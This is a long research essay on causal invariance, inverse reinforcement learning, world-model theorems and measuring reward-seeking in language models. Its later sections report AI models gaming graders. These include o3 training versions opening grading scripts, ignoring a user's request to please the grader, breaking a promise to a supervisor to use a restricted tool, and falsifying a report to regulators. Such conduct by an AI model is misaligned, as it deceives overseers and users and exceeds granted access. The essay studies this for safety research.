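Even a fully successful analysis would show what causes the *right* answer, and the model might be using something else. To find out what the model uses, an observer has to analyze what causes the model's own answer. That is often easier, because the observer can lengthen the description of a patient without changing the patient and see whether the model's answer changes.

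### Building invariance into training

Invariant risk minimisation is an attempt to turn the same idea into a training objective. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed it for cases in which nobody has supplied a list of candidate variables, such as images. The learner has two parts, a representation Φ that extracts features from the input and a predictor w that uses those features. The objective is

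minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible predictor on top of Φ in every environment.

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Suppose the model outputs a probability and the loss is squared error. If Φ extracts the infection, the best prediction for an infected patient is 90% in both A and B. If Φ extracts the description length, the best prediction for a long description is 95% in A and 50% in B. No single predictor based on length is best in both environments, so the constraint rules out length.

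This doesn't work with a score that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering "positive" for every long description is the best way to use the length in A, and it is as good as any other in B, because every way of using the length scores 50% there. The length therefore satisfies the constraint. It also does so in A and D, where the objective would then choose the length because its average score is higher. Such an outcome reward discards the information about confidence that would have revealed the change.

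Losses that do use confidence have further problems. Solving the constrained problem exactly is hard, so the practical version adds a penalty to the average loss. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied this practical version with two binary cues, much like X and Z. When the stable cue matched the label 75% of the time and the shortcut matched it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, ordinary training learned the shortcut, while the practical version learned the stable cue.

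A small change in the numbers made the practical version fail. The stable cue now matched 90% of the time, and the shortcut matched 80% or 75% of the time, depending on the environment. In an environment where the shortcut matched only 10% of the time, the squared-error losses were 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training, and 0.38 for the practical version in the limit of a very large penalty. All three gave the same yes-or-no answers, so they differed only in their confidence. Any two distinct environments were enough to determine the truly invariant predictors, but the penalty also accepted some predictors that were not invariant, and more environments of the same type would not have helped.

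### How many environments invariant risk minimisation needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments the objective needs when there are many shortcuts. In their model, the input is a mixture of stable features and d shortcut features, all with Gaussian noise, and the strength of each shortcut varies between environments. If the mixture is linear, minimizing the objective gives the best invariant predictor when the number of environments E is greater than d. If E is at most d, then typically some predictor that uses shortcuts satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor.

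The reason is that shortcuts which are unstable separately can be stable in combination. Suppose the shortcuts are the length of a description and the number of technical words in it, both on some numerical scale. For positive results they average 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. For negative results the averages are minus these values, and the noise is the same throughout. Each shortcut changes between environments, but

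2 × length + technical words

averages 5 for positive results in both (2 × 2 + 1 and 2 × 1 + 3). Its relation to the answer is the same, so it passes. A third environment with averages of 1 and 1 would expose it, because the combination would average 3 there.

Each additional environment adds one such equation, and d shortcuts provide d numbers to satisfy them, so the threshold is at E = d. Rosenfeld and colleagues expected complex data to have many more shortcut features than environments. The theorem in the original proposal required even more environments, with their number growing linearly with the number of parameters in the representation, although two were often enough in its experiments.

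The results for non-linear mixtures are worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses the stable features on inputs typical of the training environments and shortcuts elsewhere. The share of training data on which it differs from the ideal predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of shortcuts, so its penalty is very small. But if the shortcuts reverse in a sufficiently different environment, it can be wrong about 97.5% of the time. Avoiding this would require training environments that roughly cover the possible ones, and ordinary training might then do just as well.

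A simpler approach is to penalise differences in average reward between environments. For A and D, following the description length earns a mean reward of 0.94, with a variance of 0.0001, so the penalty outweighs its advantage over following the infection only if the developer multiplies the variance by more than 400. For A and C, no multiplier is large enough, because following the length earns exactly 0.95 in both.

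In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added invariance to the reinforcement learning of language models and found another problem with this penalty. Their environments were different versions of the same request, such as a multiple-choice question that a program can check and an open-ended version that a less reliable judge scores. Training can reduce the difference between two scores by lowering the better one. They therefore kept the checkable version as a fixed reference and applied the penalty only to the others.

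This improved accuracy across related versions by 12.71% and consistency on unfamiliar ones by 33.49%. These gains are good evidence that developers can make a model's behaviour more consistent across wordings and formats. They are weaker evidence about why the model behaves as it does, because a shortcut present in every version would also produce consistent scores.

### When two additional environments are enough

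Recent theorems need far fewer environments but make stronger assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that a base environment and two additional ones can identify an entire causal graph with any number of variables, even if the relations are non-linear. This result requires Gaussian noise whose spread changes between environments. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) removes the Gaussian requirement and shows that the same data also determine the mechanisms, up to a relabelling of each noise term's values.

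The case of one cause x₁ and one effect x₂ shows how this works. Let x₂ = f(x₁, s₂), where s₂ is noise independent of x₁ and f is the same in every environment. The analyst doesn't know f or s₂, but can estimate the probability density pₑ(x₁, x₂) in each environment. Let Dₑ be the log-density in the base environment minus the log-density in environment e. Its slope in the direction of x₂ is

∂Dₑ/∂x₂ = (∂s₂/∂x₂) · gₑ(s₂),

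where gₑ depends only on how the distribution of the noise s₂ changed. The first factor comes from the unknown mechanism f, which is the same in both additional environments. Dividing the slope for one by the slope for the other therefore cancels it and leaves g₁(s₂)/g₂(s₂).

That ratio depends only on s₂, so it is independent of x₁. The corresponding ratio for x₁ generally depends on both variables, because a change in x₁ also affects x₂. An independence test can therefore show which variable is the effect. With more variables, the analyst finds one that affects none of the others, removes it and repeats the procedure.

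Montagna and Locatello assume the following:

- The graph has no cycles, and no hidden variable affects two of the observed ones.
- The analyst observes the causal variables themselves, without selecting the data by outcome.
- A smooth, invertible function connects the observed variables to an equal number of independent noise terms.
- The data satisfy a version of faithfulness.
- The distribution of every noise term shifts enough between environments.

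This is consistent with the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because their learner has to discover the relevant features inside a mixture, while Montagna and Locatello's analyst already has them as separate variables.

The last assumption also conflicts with invariant causal prediction. Peters and colleagues require the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment, while the new theorem requires every noise term to change, including the one for Y. No set of environments can satisfy both requirements, so a developer would have to know which theorem to apply.

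So far, the experiments use only artificial data. With three environments and 3,000 observations from each, Montagna and Locatello's method made ordering errors that affected about 10% of the causal arrows for 3 variables and 30% for 20 variables. The established methods they compared it with used only one environment's worth of information and did no better than a random order.

### Whether language-model training data meet the assumptions

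Mathematics and programming meet one important assumption, which is that the environment doesn't change how the right answer follows from the question. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is 5050 in a textbook, an examination or a chat. The assumption is less secure when the grader also changes. If one programming environment has thorough tests and another has weak ones, the same answer to the same question can be marked wrong in the first and right in the second.

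The two-environment theorems are a poor fit for these data. They require smooth functions of continuous variables, but text and right-or-wrong scores are discrete. The answer to an arithmetic question also has no noise, so there is no noise distribution that could shift. Hidden common causes are likely too, since the source of a question can affect both its wording and its answer.

Choosing the variables is also difficult. In the patient example, X and Z were already defined, but a real question is a string of tokens. Treating the whole question as one variable doesn't show which parts of it matter, because if the question determines the right answer, this variable passes the invariance test in any set of environments.

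The environments also have to overlap. Patel points out that any relation is compatible with the evidence where an environment has no data. If a set of algebra problems and a set of programming tasks have no questions in common, comparing them doesn't show whether the same features lead to the same answers. Several versions of one question would be more useful than many unrelated tasks.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) suggests that a language model's natural equivalent of an environment is the context in which someone asks a question, such as a persona, an academic discipline, a framing or a language. Someone still has to decide which changes of context should leave the answer unchanged. Translating a sum into French shouldn't change the answer, but asking a legal question in French might, because it could reasonably suggest a different country's law. Changing the context also can't expose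 errors shared by the model's entire training corpus. To find those, the paper recommends using other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

Lambert's estimate of about a million environments in current training runs does not show that they meet Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition, E > d, because new environments can bring new shortcuts. If each of 1,000 programming environments had two weaknesses in its own tests, there would be 2,000 shortcuts, and a million such environments would have two million. Environments help more when they change the shortcuts that others contain, as B does for A.

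There is some direct evidence about training on checkable answers. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) changed prompts in ways that should not affect the answer and measured how the probabilities of the model's tokens changed. Models were highly sensitive to these changes, and the paper argues that rewarding a right answer may reinforce this sensitivity along with useful reasoning. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make models less dependent on spurious cues. Both can be true, because the effect of training can depend on the mixture of environments, as it does in the patient example. The paper's method adds information that the outcome reward lacks, because it sets each token's credit for a right answer according to how stable that token's probability is under the changed prompts.

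## What success across many environments proves about an agent

Invariant causal prediction uses varied environments to find the causes of the right answer. An observer who sees an agent's choices in many environments can also sometimes work out the agent's goal, or show that the agent must have learned how its environment works.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function here is whatever the agent is trying to maximise, which may differ from the reward it was trained on. For example, the game-playing agent that ran right could have been trying to reach the coin or the right-hand wall.

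Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two kinds:

- **Representational unidentifiability:** two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant or changing the units doesn't affect which choice is best.
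- **Experimental unidentifiability:** two reward functions fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. Moving the coin would separate the two goals of the agent that ran right.

In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a place x and passes through y on the way. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or y is slightly rewarding too. The observer can move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent now goes to y, then y is rewarding, and the observer also learns something about how the two rewards compare.

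An observer who can build any environment from the same d states can find the whole reward function as follows:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Keep the preferred states and repeat until only the best one is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α until the agent is almost indifferent. If it switches at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

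Each environment tests many states at once, so the number of environments needed is of order log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest acceptable error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, it takes about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to determine the rest.

Amin and Singh also simulated mazes in which the observer could only add or remove walls. The rewards ranged from 0 to 10, and even the best of many methods that used a single maze had an average worst-case error above 5.

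No experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since any behaviour is optimal for such an agent. The method also assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward function in every environment. A language model that pursued different goals in different contexts would violate this assumption.

### When two environments are enough

Observers often can't choose the environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two given environments are enough to identify the reward function. They assume an expert in each environment, both with the same reward function. Each expert maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of its choices, so it takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. How often it takes each action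 shows how much better some actions are than others.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with a door between them. In either room, the agent can stay or push the door. When the door is open, the agent takes the action that leads to room B 75% of the time, wherever it starts. If λ is 1 and each further step into the future counts half as much, at least two reward functions fit:

| What the agent likes | Door open: pushes in room A | Door locked: pushes in room A |
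|---|---|---|
| Being in B (2.2 more per step than being in A) | 75% | 50% |
| Pushing in A and staying in B (1.1 more than the alternative) | 75% | 75% |

When the door is locked, both actions leave the agent in the same room, so any remaining preference must be for the action itself. Observing a second expert behind a locked door therefore distinguishes a preference for the action from a preference for the room it usually leads to.

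The general condition uses the matrices T¹ₐ and T²ₐ, which contain the probabilities of moving between states after action a in each environment, and the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, which set how much future rewards count. For every action, write the block

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

and stack the blocks. The two experts identify the reward function up to an added constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Each expert leaves one unknown per state, the value of being there, which makes 2|S| unknowns. The remaining one is the constant, which no behaviour can reveal. The open and locked doors give a rank of 3, which is enough for two rooms. Two open doors with the same discount factor give only 2.

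Rolland and colleagues also prove that some goals cannot be identified no matter how many experts are observed. For example, if the state includes the weather, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, the agent's choices can't affect the weather, so they wouldn't show whether it likes sunshine.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies what an agent must know about its environment to keep doing well when the environment changes. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on the decision and the environment. An observer tells the agent how the environment has changed and sees what it decides. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

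The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention sets a variable or transforms its value without regard to the other variables. If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. This holds in almost all environments, but it can fail where, for example, a variable affects only how much the utility varies. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

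The proof includes a method for extracting the model. Take the clinic from the earlier example, where 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others test positive. The agent has to predict a patient's test result without seeing the patient, and earns 1 for a correct prediction. An observer who sees only the predictions can find the 90% figure:

1. Set the infection to "present". The agent predicts a positive result.
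2. Find an intervention that makes the agent predict the opposite, such as setting the result itself to "negative".
3. Mix the two, using the first with probability q and the second otherwise. Tell the agent q but not which intervention took place.
4. Increase q from 0 to 1 and note where the prediction changes.

The probability of a positive result is 0.9q, so an optimal agent switches at q = 5/9, where 0.9q = 0.5. The observer sees the switch and divides 0.5 by 5/9 to get 90%. Repeating this with the infection set to "absent" gives 10%, so the infection affects the result. Setting the description to "long" or "short" gives 50% both times, so the description's length does not affect the result.

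An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. If it can lose up to 0.02, the observer's estimate lies between 88% and 92%. If it can lose up to 0.1, the range is 82% to 100%.

The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't identify the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't adapt to all of these changes.

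### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition between states with an error of at most

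√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 14 percentage points for n = 11 and 4.5 points for n = 101.

The extraction method again finds the value of r at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose a button opens a gate 90% of the time. Before pressing it ten times, the agent chooses whether to aim for at most r openings or for more than r. An optimal agent aims for more than 8 when r is 8, but for at most 9 when r is 9. These choices show that P, the probability that a press opens the gate, is between about 0.84 and 0.93. More presses would narrow the range.

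An agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need a model of its environment. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

The two theorems differ in what they assume and what they recover:

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
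|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment | The goal |
| What the observer tells the agent | How the environment changed | The goal |
| Can the agent's actions affect the environment? | No | Yes |
| What the choices determine | Causal graph and its probabilities | Probability of each next state after each action |

The transition probabilities generally don't show whether one variable affects another at the same moment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

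Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires a failure rate δ below ½. This makes the result more relevant to language models, which usually sample their outputs.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that have to work out which environment they are in. If the same situation requires incompatible actions in two environments, and good agents in both are likely to reach that situation, then a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between them. But this difference alone isn't enough to recover the full transition probabilities from the memory. Two clinics that always require the same prediction might look identical in the agent's memory, even if their patients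 have different diseases.

### When reward teaches an agent the hidden state

The theorems assume that the agent already succeeds. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether agents that learn from reward also learn the hidden state of their task. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols. In the parity task, the state is the parity of the symbols so far. A small recurrent network chooses about half of the symbols, and the environment picks the rest at random. The network sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

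Allchin knew each automaton and so could calculate the best achievable reward. In the parity task, an agent that tracks the state always wins if it controls the last symbol and wins half the time otherwise, so the best average is 75%. Random play earns 50%, or two thirds of the best average.

Allchin then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the true state from the network's activations. In a separate test, the same kind of network learned the state when trained on it directly, so lack of capacity could not explain a failure.

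The results depended on the learning algorithm, the amount of training and the task. On parity, a weak algorithm never did better than random play, and the probe found almost no trace of the state, even after five times as much training. On a task about divisibility by 3, the same increase in training raised the reward from 51% to 95% of the maximum, and the probe's accuracy also rose. A stronger algorithm made progress on both tasks.

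Allchin also applied the stronger algorithm to 153 randomly generated automata. The state counts as recovered if the probe's accuracy is at least halfway from that of always guessing the most common state to 100%.

| Average reward | State recovered | State not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% of the best possible | 26 automata | 2 automata |
| Below 85% | 21 automata | 104 automata |

The network had learned the state for 26 of the 28 automata with high reward, so high reward was good evidence that it had learned the state. Low reward was weaker evidence that it had not.

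Most of the failures involved permutation automata, such as parity, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. An early symbol in such a task affects the state until the end, so the network can't discard its effect. The probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the other 50. Allchin suggests that later random symbols hide the effect of early choices on the reward, so the network gets little signal to learn from.

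Even if a probe can read the state, the network may not use it. In a separate task where the state was readable but the reward was low, Allchin edited the activations to represent a different state. The network's choice changed as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size.

In a preliminary version with Qwen2.5 language models, which answered without written reasoning, the state was readable whenever reward was high. But on one short task, the probe could already read the state with 87% accuracy before any reinforcement learning, compared with 14% by chance, so finding the state after training would not show that the reward had produced it.

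### From a recoverable model to a reasoning process

Both extraction methods use only the agent's policy, so they can't distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function, such as the three methods for finding the parity of three bits. Richens and colleagues acknowledge proving only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

In the clinic, for example, an agent could store the rule "predict positive if q is above 5/9" without representing the 90% figure. The observer would still recover 90% from its choices.

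A network of limited size that did well under every possible intervention would probably have to calculate its choices from something compact rather than store a separate rule for each case. With 20 binary variables, each of which an intervention can set to 0, set to 1 or leave alone, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. A causal model in which each variable has at most two direct causes needs no more than 80 probabilities. The difference in size is a good reason to expect something like a model inside the network, but this is a separate argument about storage, and many different algorithms could use the same 80 numbers.

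The theorem also assumes much more than a high average reward in training. Regret must be small under every intervention, including those that never occurred in training. In the earlier example, a model that follows the description length has no regret in environment A. Its regret is 0.4 in environment B, where a template sets the length, which is equivalent to one of the theorem's interventions. With that much regret, the extraction method could only narrow the share of infected patients who test positive to between 64% and 100%.

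The strict condition may sometimes be unnecessary. In an environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. It isn't clear whether this would hold for language models, whose environments are far larger.

Even near-optimal reward may be too far from the optimum to show that an agent tracks the full state. Allchin calculated that on a short task about divisibility by 7, a policy that remembers only the last four symbols can earn 96% of the best possible reward.

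The first theorem also doesn't cover many of the tasks used to train reasoning models, because Richens and Everitt exclude tasks in which a single policy is optimal in every environment. Arithmetic is such a task if the model can see the whole question, because always giving the right answer is optimal however the questions are distributed. A perfect score on arithmetic therefore doesn't imply that an agent has learned a causal model.

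Agents that write code or use websites are closer to the second theorem's setting, since they act over many steps and pursue many goals. An observer could recover how the files or websites respond to the agent's actions, but not how the agent turns that knowledge into a plan.

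## Why varied environments do not rule out tracking the grader or recognising the environment

Varied environments can expose an unwanted strategy, such as running right instead of seeking the coin, by including questions on which it scores badly. But a strategy of predicting what the grader will reward and then doing it may score well on every question, because a grader scores the new questions too.

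### The dominance argument

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks where a model must find the logical rule behind some examples. The grader checked only whether the output gave the right labels. After training on this reward, models stopped looking for rules and instead listed each example's label.

Suppose a developer tries to fix this by adding environments with a stricter grader. Grader P checks the output on the examples in the question, and grader Q checks it on new examples. The model can find the rule in 80% of tasks. A list of labels always satisfies P and never satisfies Q. If P and Q each score half of the tasks, the average rewards are:

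| Policy | Grader P | Grader Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always look for the rule | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always list the labels | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Predict the grader and do what it accepts | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Adding Q makes listing a bad strategy, but tracking the grader is still the best one. Even if Q scores 99% of the tasks, tracking the grader earns 0.802, slightly more than the 0.80 from always looking for the rule. The two strategies earn the same only if the developer removes or repairs P.

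The general argument is short. Let y\*(x) be the answer that the developer wants to question x, and let mₑ(x) be the highest expected reward that any answer to x earns in environment e. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer beats one that always gives the intended answer by

Σₓ Dₑ(x) · [ mₑ(x) − rₑ(x, y\*(x)) ],

where Dₑ(x) is the probability of question x in that environment. No term in this sum can be negative. A term is zero if the intended answer earns the most reward, and positive if some other answer earns more. Since this holds in each environment separately, it also holds for every mixture of environments. In the language of game theory, tracking the grader weakly dominates doing what the developer intended.

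*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that more varied training questions may not stop a model from tracking the grader if the model correctly anticipates its graders.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the grader is predictable. Suppose 3% of training questions have a faulty grader that accepts only a particular wrong answer. A model that always gives the right answer gets an average reward of 0.97. Another model detects half of the faulty graders and gives the answers they accept, but it also mistakes 2% of the sound graders for faulty ones and gives them a wrong answer. Its average reward is 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.966, so trying to track the grader lowers its reward. If it misjudged only 1% of the sound graders, its average reward would be 0.975, which is higher than the first model's.

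Grader-tracking therefore increases reward only when a model can tell faulty graders from sound ones fairly accurately, and the rarer the faults, the more accurate it has to be. It would fail completely if two graders looked identical from the prompt but rewarded opposite answers. However, models that can use tools can look for the grader instead of guessing. Højmark and colleagues report that training versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal this kind of behaviour.

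Predicting the grader must also rarely or never cause the model to fail. Suppose thinking about the grader makes a model run out of space in 1% of its attempts, but the model otherwise satisfies every grader. It then earns 0.99 on average, more than the 0.97 earned by the model that ignores graders. But if only 0.5% of graders were faulty, the model that ignores them would earn 0.995. When tracking graders causes failures like these, a developer can make it earn less than ignoring them even with imperfect graders. But training may also reduce these failures, for example if the model learns to anticipate graders without writing anything about them.

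Finally, the model has to be able to produce what the grader rewards. A model that knows the grader will accept only the correct sum from 1 to 100 still has to work out that the sum is 5050, so a grader-tracking model needs the same arithmetic as any other. On questions like this, the two policies may even carry out the same calculation and differ only in what they would do if the grader rewarded something else.

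The dominance argument compares finished policies, so it doesn't show that training will produce the one that tracks the grader. Apollo Research's prediction that varied training favours general strategies gives some reason to expect that it will. Whether it does is an empirical question that rewards can't settle where the grader and the developer agree.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of their tests, a user asks for an odd number, but metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. A version of o3 from late in training ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

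By this definition, a model can earn a high reward without being reward-seeking. A well-known game-playing agent learned to drive a boat in circles and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. It exploited its reward but had no concept of a grader, so it was not reward-seeking. The models that listed labels might not have been either, since they could have learned listing as a habit.

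The definition also does not specify a motive. A model's goal might be the grader's approval itself, or it might be to avoid being changed by training so that it can pursue something else later. With either goal, the model's behaviour would depend on its beliefs about the grader while a grader is present. A model might also track the grader when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation, so any measurement applies only to the kind of task tested.

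A model can act on a belief without writing it down, so reading its traces can miss reward-seeking. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Telling the model what the grader rewards is also unreliable, because the model may treat the statement as a test. One model in the study gave an answer that looked loyal to users, but it had reasoned that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

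Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They generated documents about a fictional world, such as articles, memos and transcripts, and trained the models to predict the text. One invented screencast script, for example, included the claim that solutions written in a certain style pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. The documents described only the preferences of the grader and others, and not how AI models behave, because the models could otherwise have just imitated the behaviour they had read about.

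Most of the preferences concerned harmless matters of programming style in the language Python:

- building a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or with a loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop

Besides the grader, the documents covered three other "authorities" that a model might follow: the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European Union law. The law served as a control because it seemed the least likely to matter to a model writing code.

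### Why two beliefs have to change in opposite directions

Suppose a model reads that the grader likes list comprehensions, and then uses more of them. It might be trying to please the grader. It might also have inferred from this that the developer probably likes them too, and be trying to please the developer.

A simple model of the problem makes this clearer. Let R be the share of programs that use comprehensions, and let

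ln( R / (1 − R) ) = g · G + d · D.

G is +1 if the model believes that the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes that the grader prefers loops. D is defined the same way for the developer. The numbers g and d measure how much the model cares about the grader's and the developer's preferences, respectively.

The experiment can't distinguish a model that follows only the grader (g = 1, d = 0) from one that follows only the developer (g = 0, d = 1) if both assume that the developer agrees with the grader. Documents about the grader then change G and D together, so both models use comprehensions 73% of the time after reading that the grader prefers them, and 27% of the time after reading that it prefers loops.

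When the documents say that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops, the first model uses comprehensions 73% of the time and the second uses them 27% of the time. Swapping the two preferences in the documents reverses the results.

Højmark and colleagues couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please from early experiments that changed one belief at a time. They had trained the model to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that European law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law. The measured shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described. According to OpenAI's account of the study, one-sided documents may also work just by making comprehensions more salient.

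The final method therefore trains two copies of each model on opposite worlds. If f is one of the styles and ¬f is its alternative, the result is the log-odds gap

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit R = ln( R / (1 − R) ).

R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the model uses style f when it believes that the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers ¬f. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

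Log-odds are useful because a rate near 0% or 100% can move only a few percentage points closer to that limit. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, and so does going from 98% to about 99.5%, a change of only 1.5 percentage points. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% and 100%, so the researchers calculated each rate as if they had seen one more attempt with the style and one more without it. A style that never appears in 300 attempts then has a rate of 0.33%.

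In the simple model above, the gap equals 2(g − d), so it measures only the grader's weight relative to the developer's. The gap is zero both for a model that gives neither any weight and for one that gives them equal weight. The gap can also grow because the model has stopped giving weight to the developer, even if it gives the grader no more weight than before.

### Testing the method on models with known targets

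To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please different authorities. They told the model to act for one authority on tasks where the authorities disagreed, and kept the attempts that followed that authority's wishes. The model then rewrote its reasoning to leave out the instruction, so that pleasing the authority looked like the model's own goal. The researchers then trained a version of the model on the rewritten attempts.

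On short Python tasks, every gap pointed to the right authority. For the model trained to please the grader, reversing the preferences of the grader and users changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The method also identified the right authority in most comparisons on three more complicated sets of tasks.

The exception was the model trained to please users, whose average gap on those three sets of tasks slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to this model's training. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training instilled the preference for users less robustly than the other preferences. The gaps did move towards users compared with the original model.

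This explanation is plausible, so the sign of a single gap is not reliable evidence of whose approval a model optimises for. Comparing two versions of a model is more reliable. If the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users, for example, that would bias both versions in roughly the same way.

### How the gap changed during o3's training

The main experiment compared four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

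The average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on tasks with ethical dilemmas and on a standard set of programming exercises.

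The comparison with European law is particularly useful because a fictional law probably never had much influence on how o3 writes code. It's therefore hard to attribute a growing gap between the grader and the law to the model becoming less sensitive to the law. The model most likely became more sensitive to the grader.

Later versions might also have been better at absorbing or remembering the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the increase. The other gaps changed little, which is some evidence against better memory. It is not conclusive, because a model that cares equally about users and OpenAI's leadership will show no gap between them however well it remembers the documents.

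Another experiment replaced programming style with honesty. In one fictional world, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave the model a task that requires a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, the model must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

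| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late version recalled a document saying that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it didn't finish the task. It made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this example because it was so explicit.

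The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, but it had done so about as often before reading any documents, so this knowledge didn't make it less honest. The opposite documents had a large effect, reducing the rate to 9% even though they said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. The evidence therefore most strongly supports the claim that the late version's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

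A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators, gave a similar result. The gap was small early in training and large later.

o3 may still care about things other than reward. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubted that o3 would take direct control of its reward signal if it could. They thought it more likely that o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, but also expected reinforcement learning to make sufficiently capable models at least partly seek whatever training selects for. Højmark and colleagues' results fit this view, because they measure how much a belief matters on particular tasks, not whether a model has other goals.

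### Models that had learned to cheat

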